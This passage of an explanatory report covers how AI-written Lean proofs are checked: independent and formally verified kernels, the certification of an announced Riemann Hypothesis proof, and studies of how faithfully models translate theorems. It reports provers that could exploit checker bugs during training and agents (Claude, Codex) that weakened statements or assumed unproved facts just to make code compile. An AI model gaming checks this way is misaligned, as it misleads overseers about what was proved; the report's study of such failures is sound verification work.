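Even this may underestimate the danger. A prover that can test the checkers separately might need about 1,000 attempts to find a bug in the first and another 1,000 to find one in the second. If the two bugs can be combined in one proof, the total is about 2,000 attempts instead of a million. The attempts add because the prover can look for one bug at a time, whereas the odds of an honest author hitting both by accident would multiply. Not all bugs can be combined this way, but the two behind the Collatz proof could. And if all the checkers share a bug, the prover has to find only that one, however many checkers there are.

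Breitner says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to, though he has seen publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. This is reassuring about the systems he and his colleagues have seen, but it is weaker evidence about training, where a model may make millions of attempts and is rewarded whenever the checker accepts one. Outsiders would not normally see those attempts.

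A developer would therefore be wise to keep one checker out of training and use it only for audits. The model could not then learn that checker's faults by trial and error, though it might still learn a fault that the checker shares with those used in training.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of Lean checkers, had 36 entries by December 2026. Having more checkers makes it harder to find a bug that they all share, especially if different people wrote them, but it does not rule one out.

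### Checkers that come with a proof

Trusting the checker would take a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Carneiro has been working for years on such a proof for Lean4Lean, including the theory behind it. In October de Moura expected the proof within a few months. By December there were rumours that AI had completed the theoretical part, but nobody had published it.

Breitner used a different approach and finished sooner. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the result, con-leche, as the first Lean kernel that is both written in Lean and proven consistent. Anthropic's Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's heavy supervision.

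The proof interprets each type in Lean's logic as a set, and each object of that type as a member of the set. Propositions are types too, so a proof of a proposition becomes a member of the corresponding set. The proposition `False` becomes the empty set. The theorem about con-leche is that everything it accepts can be interpreted this way. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible.

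This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking method, including ones nobody has thought of. It also eases the worry that Lean's logic might be inconsistent, although it assumes that set theory is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians do. Con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking all of Mathlib, and it finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads (streams of work that a processor can run in parallel).

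The proof covers the program as written, but a computer runs a compiled version of it. A bug in Lean's compiler, or in the supporting code that handles large numbers, could still lead to a wrong answer. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows con-leche's checking method. To make both programs wrong, a compiler bug would have to affect Lean and Rust in the same way, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

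The verification is somewhat circular because the official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and a bug in that kernel could in principle have let through a faulty proof. People also have to read the theorem about con-leche and confirm that it means what they intend, as with any formal statement. I would still trust con-leche more than an unverified checker, since a failure would require mistakes in both the verification and the program.

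Since version 4.35.0, Lean has come with the proof checkers nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche and con-ron as well as its own kernel. A single command exports a project and checks it with all of them.

### Buzzard's four questions

Even a perfect kernel can check only what somebody gives it. On November 12, 2026, Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask when someone claims that a theorem is "checked in Lean", especially if AI wrote the code. The Xena post discusses them at length, and Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* gives a short version of all four:

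1. Is the formal statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a flaw in Lean?

The first question needs a human expert. The others are mostly jobs for software, although somebody has to run it.

Lean is a programming language, so compiling a Lean file can run programs its author put in it. Buzzard puts AI-generated projects in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because such code could in theory delete all his files. A malicious program might also interfere with the checking. The solution is to export the finished proof as a plain data file and check that file in a separate process. The exported file contains definitions, statements and proofs, but no code that will run. Exporting would not have stopped the July bug, which survives in exported proofs.

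The third question is necessary because a project can contain hundreds of thousands of theorems, and a headline theorem may not mean what its familiar name suggests. Comparator is a tool designed for this problem. The person who wants the proof writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and leaves `sorry` in place of the proof, and the prover supplies a solution file. According to Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, a settings file then names the theorems to compare and the axioms the solution may use. Comparator checks that the statements in the two files match, that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.

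Comparator can also run nanoda as a second kernel, but the example in its documentation leaves this option off. Someone who copied those settings in July would have had no protection against the Collatz bug.

### Certifying the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

On November 20, eight days after Buzzard's post, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Mint (2026), he said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered a large part of the mathematics around it. Nobody could rely on his understanding, so the case for the proof rested on the checkers.

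The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to all complex numbers except s = 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which they call the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the other zeros have real part 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to x stays within roughly √x · log x of its expected value.

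Alpöge did not have to write his own statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, because experts had already put one in Mathlib. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) shows that it takes up only a line of code. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s that is neither 1 nor a trivial zero, then the real part of s is 1/2. But the meaning of that line depends on `riemannZeta`, Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. If someone had tampered with that definition, the same line could have meant something much easier to prove.

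Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ruled out tampering of this kind. He compared all 8,322 Mathlib files that the proof used, and 378 files from other libraries that Mathlib needs, with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte.

The five headline theorems in Alpöge's main file are the Riemann Hypothesis and four others, which include the corresponding claim for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Sutherland ran `#print axioms` on each theorem. The command listed only `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`, so none of the proofs relies, even indirectly, on an unfinished step or extra assumption. His audit also found no axioms declared outside Lean's core.

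**Compilation.** All 175,187 modules (separate files) in the project compiled without errors. Sutherland's run finished at 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. He used Lean 4.33.1, which included the July and August fixes described above. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of other people also compiled the project and got the same export file.

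The exported proof is a 7.7-gigabyte download that expands to about 62 gigabytes. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that somebody rebuilt the whole project in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the computer, and got an identical export. The rebuild matters because malicious code could otherwise have altered the proof during compilation, before it reached the checkers.

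Volunteers wrote a separate challenge file that imported only Mathlib and stated the five theorems without proofs. Con-leche's comparison mode, which is independent of Comparator, confirmed that Alpöge's code proves all five. Comparator's check of the statements and axioms also succeeded.

Most of the checkers' results arrived within hours, as the table shows. The times come from Sutherland, and the results for con-ron and for Lean's kernel on the full export come from Maier.

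| Checker | What it checked | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | Every compiled module | Accepted | Finished about 18:17 UTC on November 20 |
| nanoda | The full export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche | The full export | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| Lean4Lean | Every compiled module | Accepted | Finished about 21:55 UTC on November 20 |
| con-ron | The full export | Accepted by November 22 | No figure given |
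| Lean's own kernel | The full export | Still running on November 22 | Many hours |

None of the checkers rejected the proof, but three had technical problems. Lean4Lean stopped on five modules that needed more steps than its default limit allowed, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 could not process one of the proof's inductive types, so they neither accepted nor rejected the proof. A newer version of con-leche could process it, and accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in the export.

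### How strong the certification is

On November 21, one day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities said they had "full confidence" in the proof. In their joint statement, which the Lean FRO endorsed, they answered yes to the first three of Buzzard's four questions. On the fourth, they cited several independent checkers and the correctness proofs of con-leche and con-ron.

The statement was slightly premature in saying that Lean's official kernel had checked the exported proof. According to Maier, that run had still not finished on the morning of November 22, and *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) also describes it as unfinished in Sutherland's log after that day's update. This probably matters little, because the same kernel had already accepted every compiled module and other checkers had accepted the export. But Comparator's full run also had to wait for the kernel, and Maier reports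 that Buzzard was holding out for that result.

A related test did finish. Mathematicians already knew that the Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, a statement about the sum of a number's divisors. Volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization to derive the inequality, and the combined proof passed a full Comparator run. Because the combined proof relies on Alpöge's, this run should have checked his proof too.

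The independent checkers were especially important here because some of Alpöge's code skips the front-end checks that Lean normally performs. Skipping them is legitimate and can save time, but it leaves the kernel as the only safeguard. The July bug could do harm only when someone bypassed the front end in this way.

Claude helped to write the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and was also involved in checking it. It wrote con-leche, one of the checkers, and Sutherland used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to run his checks. This would be a concern if con-leche had been the only checker, but people had written Lean's kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean for other purposes, and all three accepted the proof in some form. Sutherland also published his logs and files, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks without Claude.

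The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no mathematician can confirm "with full certainty" that the proof is correct. This is true, but full certainty is a very high standard. The Kepler referees were only 99% certain. The association published its statement about three hours before the joint statement, when many of the checks had already succeeded. The association's other main complaint, that nobody understands the proof, is harder to answer and has little to do with whether the checkers work.

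Maier reports that Sutherland told Scientific American the chance of anything fishy was "approximately zero". That seems reasonable to me. The theorem could be false only if several checkers, including two with their own correctness proofs, were all wrong about the same proof, or if experts had missed a mistake in a well-known definition.

Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. Under its rules, the institute will consider an award only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. The Lean files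 do not come with a conventional paper, so the two years may not have started. Even if a qualifying publication had appeared immediately, the institute could not have considered the prize before late 2028.

On December 3, Breitner still described Alpöge's work simply as an AI-written proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Mathematicians who use Lean seem to have accepted the result long before the Clay Institute's timetable would allow a prize.

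### Who has a big enough computer?

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had already shown how demanding these checks can be. Buzzard was running a five-year project to formalize the theorem in Lean. De Moura said in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that Buzzard laughed in April 2026 when someone asked whether AI would help. A few months later, Claude had formalized the theorem.

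Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof. When he tried to compile it, his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he could not make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, so Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where it compiled.

Rechecking the Riemann export requires much less memory. Sutherland recommends about 100 gigabytes for Comparator and says that con-leche needs about 50. These figures aren't directly comparable with the Fermat one, because Buzzard compiled the Fermat proof from its source code, while someone who downloads the Riemann export can skip that step. They then have to trust that the export came from Alpöge's code, which is fairly safe to assume because dozens of people produced the same file.

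The Riemann proof took surprisingly little computing time to check. Con-leche used at most three and a half hours of thread time, whereas the inequalities in the Kepler proof took about 5,000 processor-hours. The two proofs involve very different kinds of work, so the gap is due more to the huge numerical calculations behind Kepler than to progress in checkers. Still, a proof with far more code can take much less time to check.

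Larger projects are on the way. De Moura mentions a proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem that has more than 50 million lines, and says Lean users are proposing libraries of over a billion. If the export grew in proportion to the code, a billion lines would produce a file of about 3.6 terabytes, and con-leche would need about 3 terabytes of memory to check it. De Moura says the current approach to external checking does not scale to projects of this size.

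The Lean FRO is working on more compact export files and on incremental checking, which would let external checkers recheck only the changed parts of a project. Without such improvements, the largest AI-written proofs could become too big for most universities to check independently, and outsiders might again have to borrow a computer from the company whose proof they want to test.

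## How often does an automatic translation state the wrong theorem?

Experts had already stated the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean before Alpöge and Claude proved it. Most theorems have no formal statement, so a person or an AI system has to write one. When an AI system writes the statement and leaves `sorry` in place of the proof, researchers call the task statement autoformalization. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) distinguishes this from translating whole proofs. The formal statement can compile and still make a different claim from the original.

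How often a translation states the wrong theorem depends on the system and the mathematics. An agent built on GPT-5.2 got the meaning wrong in about 30% of the textbook statements for which it produced compiling code. Two newer models seem to do far better on the same textbooks. Published results for research-level mathematics are much worse.

### Three translations of one theorem

A standard theorem of analysis is that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A compact set of real numbers is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints included. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give three Lean versions, shown here in standard notation:

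```lean
-- (A)
theorem evt_A {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x

-- (B)
theorem evt_B {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x

-- (C)
theorem evt_C {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
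```

All three compile, but only (A) is faithful. Its last line means that K contains a point x where f(x) is at least as large as f(y) for every y in K.

(B) leaves out the condition that K is not empty. An empty set contains no x at all, so (B) is false.

(C) swaps the order of "there is an x" and "for every y". It requires only that for each y there is some x, which may depend on y, with f(y) ≤ f(x). Taking x = y always works, so (C) holds for every function, continuous or not, on every set.

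Anyone who tries to prove (B) will probably notice the mistake, because no valid proof exists. (B) leaves out a condition, which makes it stronger than the textbook theorem, so if Lean did accept a proof of (B), the textbook theorem would follow. The main risk is that someone mistakes a disproof of (B) for a disproof of the textbook theorem. (C) is more dangerous because it can be proved in one line. Lean accepts that proof just as it accepts a proof of (A), although the system that wrote it has done no analysis.

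(B) is also awkward because it is the literal translation. Like the English sentence, it doesn't mention empty sets, while (A) adds a condition that mathematicians take for granted. A good translator has to know when to add such a condition, and graders can disagree about whether adding it was right.

### Grading 227 textbook statements

The most careful measurement so far is in *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), which uses 227 statements from four free university textbooks: 97 in algebra, 63 in topology, 48 in real analysis and 19 in complex analysis. The books contain no Lean code, so there is no official translation to compare with, and a statement may have several faithful translations.

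Zhang and colleagues therefore used models as graders. They accepted a translation if it compiled and if GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, grading separately, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. They tested eight systems this way. Seven had one attempt at each statement. The eighth was an agent that could get a draft from another model, search Mathlib and the web, and revise its code in response to Lean's error messages.

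In the table, a rejection is a translation that compiled but was not accepted. The last column shows how many rejections turned out to be real translation errors.

| System | Compiled | Accepted | Real errors among rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover | 11.1% | 4.6% | 14 of 14 |
| Goedel-Prover | 20.7% | 6.2% | 32 of 33 |
| Herald | 21.6% | 10.1% | 23 of 26 |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 33.6% | 12.4% | 44 of 46 |
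| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3% | 13.8% | 11 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 7 of 9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, one attempt | 28.6% | 27.3% | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 54 of 67 |

Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover specialize in proving existing Lean statements. They did badly here, partly because they often started a proof when instructed to write only a statement.

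People judged the agent's rejections. For the other seven systems, Claude Opus 5.5, which had access to Lean, classified each rejection, and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the classification. Zhang and colleagues first tested this two-stage review on rejections that people had already judged, and it found 47 of the 57 real errors, missing about one in six.

The graders accepted 131 of the agent's 198 compiling translations and rejected 67. Three reviewers who could not see the grades read all 67 rejected translations and by majority vote found 54 wrong and 13 faithful. Another expert read a sample of 70 accepted translations and found 3 unfaithful. At that rate, about 6 of the 131 accepted translations would be wrong, bringing the total to about 60 errors in 198 translations, or 30%. The graders caught roughly nine in ten of the errors and wrongly rejected roughly one in ten of the faithful translations.

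A second audit used Aristotle, a system from Harmonic, on 60 randomly chosen statements. One output was missing. The acceptance rule agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 54 of the other 59, and LeanScorer, an older automatic grader, agreed with the majority on 45.

The human verdicts are somewhat unreliable too. Among the agent's rejected translations, one reviewer judged 22 of 67 faithful, while a stricter one passed 8 of the 62 they scored. Two of the four reviewers also wrote the paper. Lean later showed that the majority, despite graduate training, had accepted at least three unfaithful translations, including one that is false because it omits the condition a ≤ b.

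### What the errors look like

Some errors are obvious on inspection. In the output of the systems that had one attempt, Zhang and colleagues found statements whose conclusion was just `True`, statements that are true by definition, and statements whose conditions contradict one another. Any competent prover would prove these immediately, as with (C).

Other errors are harder to spot. In one textbook exercise, a complex function g on a region Z has a logarithm exactly when g is never zero and g turns every loop in Z into a loop that can shrink to a point without touching zero. For the second condition, the agent wrote that for every loop γ in Z there exists a shrinkable loop at the corresponding point. This loop doesn't have to be the image of γ, and a loop that stays at one point always qualifies, so the condition is always met. The translation therefore means that every function without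 zeros has a logarithm, which is false for g(z) = z on the plane without the origin.

Library conventions can also make a translation state the wrong theorem. Another exercise is to prove that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. The agent translated this almost word for word, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but does not contain the identity. The three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. Gemini gave it 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6.

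Neither statement can be proved, so a later attempt at a proof would probably have exposed the errors. The 30% figure is therefore too high as an estimate of how many wrong theorems would end up with a Lean proof. Errors that make the statement weaker or trivial matter most for oversight.

### Repairing code until it compiles

Zhang and colleagues also tested the agent with every combination of its three tools. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the graders accepted 45 of them. With Lean's error messages as its only tool, it produced 203, and the graders accepted 127. The feedback nearly tripled the number of accepted translations, but it also increased the number that compiled and that the graders judged to have the wrong meaning, from 9 to 76.

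For an agent in this loop, any change that removes an error message counts as progress, even if it alters the theorem. Across the settings with feedback, the graders accepted 82.9% of translations that took one or two steps but only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24.

Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing*, saw similar behaviour when they gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex complete written proofs to formalize. Without explicit warnings, Claude tried only to get the files to compile, and sometimes assumed an inequality that it should have proved. They eventually included an instruction to prefer a faithful statement with its proof left as "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof, over a dishonest theorem.

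The instructions helped, but experts still had to correct statements. Claude first stated a theorem about real matrices for a more abstract kind of object. After a correction, it switched to complex matrices, because Mathlib has some of the necessary theory only for complex numbers, and it needed another correction to state the theorem for real matrices. In another case, Codex could not prove Taylor's theorem for functions of several variables and replaced it with the one-variable version. When Tekriwal and colleagues repeated the instruction, Codex restored the full theorem with a `sorry` in place of the proof, which Aristotle then supplied.

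An agent that writes both the statement and the proof can avoid a hard proof by changing the statement. A Comparator challenge file prevents this, as long as whoever writes or approves the file has read it properly.

Another approach is to change the reward in training. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, point out that most provers learn from Lean's yes-or-no verdict, which counts a proof of the wrong theorem as a success. On their own scale from 0 to 1, a complete proof of a wrong statement gets 0.30, while a correct statement with an unfinished proof gets 0.50. This favors stating the theorem correctly over finishing the proof, as long as the check on the statement is sound. During training, they can compare each output with a reference translation, but a new theorem doesn't have one.

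### When the translator is better than the grader

Zhang and colleagues later ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on the same 227 statements, with one attempt per statement and no tools. Astra's translations compiled 94.3% of the time and Opus's 96.0%. GPT-5.2, now the only grader, accepted 83.3% of each model's translations, compared with 20.7% for its own single attempts.

The grader rejected 54 of the two models' compiling translations. The two-stage review attributed only 4 of these rejections to translation errors, 1 by Astra and 3 by Opus. It attributed 32 to grader errors, 11 to defective textbook statements, and 7 to a mixture of grader errors and defective statements.

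Lean confirms part of this without relying on the reviewers. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 accepted one model's translation and rejected the other's, although Lean can prove the two equivalent. In one of these pairs, the translations were identical but received grades of 10 and 2. GPT-5.2 also rejected a correct translation because it miscalculated a product of permutations.

The arithmetic of testing explains why a grader that worked well for the agent looks so poor here. Let e be the share of translations that are wrong, f the share of faithful translations that the grader wrongly rejects, and m the share of wrong ones that it misses. The share of its rejections that are real errors is then

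e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

Suppose that f and m are both 10%, which is about what the audits suggest for the agent. If 300 out of 1,000 translations are wrong, the grader rejects 270 of them along with 70 of the 700 good ones, so 79% of the translations it rejects are actually wrong. If only 10 out of 1,000 are wrong, it rejects 9 of them and 99 good ones, and the share falls to 8%. The share falls because there are fewer wrong translations to catch, while the grader's error rates stay the same.

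Repeated grading and added context did not help much. After GPT-5.2 graded each rejected translation five more times, 37 of the 50 unjustified rejections remained, and it accepted 2 of the 4 translations with real errors. Giving it the relevant Mathlib definitions made almost no difference. If a developer used such a grader to train a strong translator, most of the penalties would be for correct translations, and the translator would learn to write whatever style of Lean the grader tends to accept.

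Astra and Opus may make errors in more than about 1% of textbook translations, because nobody reviewed the 189 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted from each model. The graders missed about a tenth of the errors in the agent's work, but a stronger model's remaining errors may well be harder to see.

One of the errors the review did catch shows why. Opus's translation was supposed to count the different groups with n elements, treating groups with the same structure as one. Its code compared them using Lean's default multiplication on the numbers from 0 to n − 1, instead of each group's own operation, so the count was always 1, although there are two groups with four elements. A reader could easily miss this because Lean fills in the choice of multiplication automatically.

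The results also warrant caution because Opus 5.5 carried out the first stage of the review and so judged its own translations. The textbooks are also public on GitHub, so both models may have seen them in training.

The statements are also far from research mathematics. Jana and colleagues cite a result from ShadowBench, which contains 178 research-level examples. The best agent's code compiled for 61.8% of the statements but matched the intended meaning for only 11.2%, so more than four in five of the translations that compiled were wrong. ShadowBench came out in August 2026, before the public release of either Astra or Opus 5.5, so the newest models may do much better. Some research statements also rest on thousands of lines of new definitions that a reader would have to check.

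### Other ways to test a translation

Since model graders are unreliable in this way, researchers have looked for tests that depend less on one model's opinion.

In **back-translation**, a model turns the Lean statement back into English, and a person or another model compares the result with the original. This should catch (C), which sounds trivial in plain English. It would probably miss (B), because the natural English version of (B) is the original sentence. The matrix exercise has the same problem, because "closed under inverses" is a fair description of the Lean code even though Mathlib's inverse is a different operation.

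If a trusted translation already exists, a new one can be checked against it by searching for a Lean proof that each implies the other. Zhang and colleagues did this with a method called BEq, which proved 113 of 183 pairs of expert-confirmed translations equivalent. The other 70 pairs remain unresolved, because failing to find a proof does not show that two statements differ.

This test is also limited because any two true theorems imply each other. Lean could prove that (A) and (C) are equivalent by proving each one separately and ignoring the other. To prevent this, BEq limits the search and requires each proof to use the statement it starts from. Even so, Zhang and colleagues note that a checked equivalence does not by itself show that two statements make the same claim.

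**Consequence probes.** Mohammad and Sheikh test a translation by what follows from it, which doesn't require a trusted version:

1. They alter the English statement mechanically, for example by dropping a condition or swapping two quantifiers ("for every" and "there is").
2. A model writes probes, which are short claims that should follow from the original but not from the altered version, or the other way round.
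3. Another model translates the probes into Lean.
4. Lean spends up to 30 seconds on each, trying to prove that the translation implies the probe or that the probe implies the translation.
5. The more often the results differ from what the English statement predicts, the lower the translation scores.

For the maximum-value theorem, one possible probe is the statement that a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 has an upper bound. This follows easily from (A), because the maximum is an upper bound, but (C) does not help prove it. However, the probe is itself a true theorem, so a strong enough prover could prove it from Mathlib without using (C), and would then report that (C) implies it. The test can therefore distinguish (A) from (C) only while the prover is too weak to prove the probe on its own. Mohammad and Sheikh expect stronger provers to reduce false alarms. That is plausible,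 but stronger provers would also make this kind of error harder to detect.

Mohammad and Sheikh tested the probes on DriftBench, their collection of Lean statements with labelled errors. With false alarms on 3% of the faithful translations, the probes detected 89.6% of the errors, compared with 63.3% for a model grader and 58.9% for back-translation. On 384 translations that an AI system had written, the probes agreed with experts almost as well as two experts agreed with each other.

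These figures come from a workshop paper with several slips, so they support only tentative conclusions. The stated size of DriftBench is 2,183 pairs, but the published breakdown adds up to 2,132. In the abstract, the simple compilation test detects 41.2% of errors, but in the results it detects 11.4% and a different test detects 41.2%. The main test set also contains errors generated by mechanical rules much like those used to design the probes, which probably makes those errors easier to find.

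In a more worrying example from Mohammad and Sheikh, the original theorem is that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. In other words, if a structure-preserving map between groups sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two different elements to the same element. The translation replaced groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses. It passed the probes, and Mohammad and Sheikh treat the change as a matter of convention, but the translated statement is false. One counterexample is the map from pairs of natural numbers to natural numbers, both under addition, that sends (a, b) to a + b. Only (0, 0) goes to 0, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) both go to 1.

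They recommend the method for deciding which translations experts should read first, and this seems the right use for it.

### When the page does not settle the meaning

A statement in a textbook often depends on something stated many pages earlier. In Sheldon Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right*, the letter F stands for either the real or the complex numbers, and later theorems rely on this without repeating it. ProofNet, a widely used benchmark, included a translation of one such theorem that covered only the complex numbers. Experts later judged it unfaithful and corrected it. If a large library were built on the narrower version, later results about real spaces could not use that theorem.

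Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, tested whether models can find such errors when given the surrounding text. Four experts linked each phrase in 460 pairs of English and Lean statements to the code that expresses it, marking every mismatch. They found errors in 296 pairs.

GPT-6 Astra was the best of eight models at locating the errors. It judged whether a pair was faithful with 93.1% accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful pairs. But it found all the errors in only 34.3% of the faulty pairs, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more errors. It also missed most of the errors that involved the surrounding text. The scoring is strict, since a model has to mark the right words as well as notice that something is wrong. Still, someone who fixes the one error the model points out may reasonably think the translation is now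 faithful.

An error can also be in the Lean definitions that a theorem's statement depends on. *MechAlign* (2026) describes a tool that collects these definitions so that a review agent can inspect them together.

Sometimes the available text does not determine what the author meant. Feng and colleagues prepared 146 pairs without the surrounding text. In 85 of them, the Lean statement was faithful on one reasonable reading and unfaithful on another, so the correct verdict was "undecidable". For these pairs, Astra's verdict was "undecidable" 28.2% of the time, "unfaithful" 46.3% and "faithful" 25.5%.

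Astra's difficulty was with ambiguous wording, not with the mathematics. When Feng and colleagues supplied text that settled the meaning one way or the other, Astra correctly classified 96.9% of the faithful versions and all of the unfaithful ones. Without that text, it usually picked one reading and did not mention that there was another.

When a textbook statement is wrong, a grader also has to choose between accepting a literal translation and accepting a corrected one. Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of their 227 statements as false as written, missing context or using an undefined term. For three of the false ones, Opus added the condition that makes the theorem true, such as that a space is not empty, while Astra translated the mistake literally. GPT-5.2 gave Astra 10 out of 10 and rejected Opus's repairs. On a fourth false statement, it did the reverse. Both policies are defensible,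 but a grader should apply one consistently, and someone who wants to rely on the theorem would do better to ask the author.

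## How can anyone tell that a research-level statement says what was meant?

Kevin Buzzard's botched version of Fermat's Last Theorem is about as easy to catch as a wrong statement can be. It compiles, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a very short proof refutes it:

```lean
example : ¬ (∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n) := by
  intro h
  exact h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

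The last line applies the claim to a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, where it fails. Mathlib's statement avoids this by requiring a, b and c to be nonzero. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that Comparator matched Mathlib's version to the theorem Claude proved.

A reader needs to know one fact about Lean to spot Buzzard's mistake, and the statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. But a research theorem may use terms that rest on hundreds of earlier definitions, and an error in any of them changes what the theorem means without changing its text.

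### How much unreviewed code is under a statement

Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, with its conditions rearranged, amounts to this:

```lean
def RH : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 → (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) →
    riemannZeta s = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The condition with `-2 * (n + 1)` excludes the trivial zeros. It uses n + 1 instead of n because n can be 0, the same problem as in Fermat. The condition `s ≠ 1` is there because a Lean function must have a value everywhere, even at 1, where the zeta function is undefined on paper.

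The rest depends on `riemannZeta`, and there is good evidence that its definition is right. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe Mathlib's theory of the zeta function and related functions, including a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. A badly wrong definition would probably have blocked some of these proofs. Mathlib also contains proofs that `riemannZeta` equals the usual infinite sum when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard result in complex analysis, only one function away from 1 has both properties, so a sceptic can read those two theorems instead of the definition.

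The Hodge conjecture is much harder to state. It is roughly that certain topological features of a shape defined by polynomial equations all come from smaller shapes of the same kind inside it. Stating it requires the cycle class map, which assigns a topological feature to each smaller shape, and Mathlib doesn't have this map. In November 2026, Xena described a proposed Lean statement of the conjecture that relied on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

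The same difficulty arises with the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that Axiom's system has already proved. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to Plus' *advent calendar door 24 enormous theorem*, the complete list consists of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

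Axiom's formal statement is in the Tau Ceti library. Lean FRO's *Tau Ceti* says that people direct and review the library's roadmaps, but AI contributors write all the code. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of those lines are crucial because they contain the definitions. These include the definitions of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. He has not met anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

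| Theorem | Lines to read beyond Mathlib | State of review, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann Hypothesis | None | Experts reviewed the definitions for Mathlib |
| Hodge conjecture | Over 10,000 | Proposed to a repository that requires human review |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 | Buzzard knew of no careful human check |

At a guessed rate of 50 lines an hour, a specialist would need 14 working days to check Axiom's definitions. That is tedious but possible, unlike reading a proof of 13 million lines.

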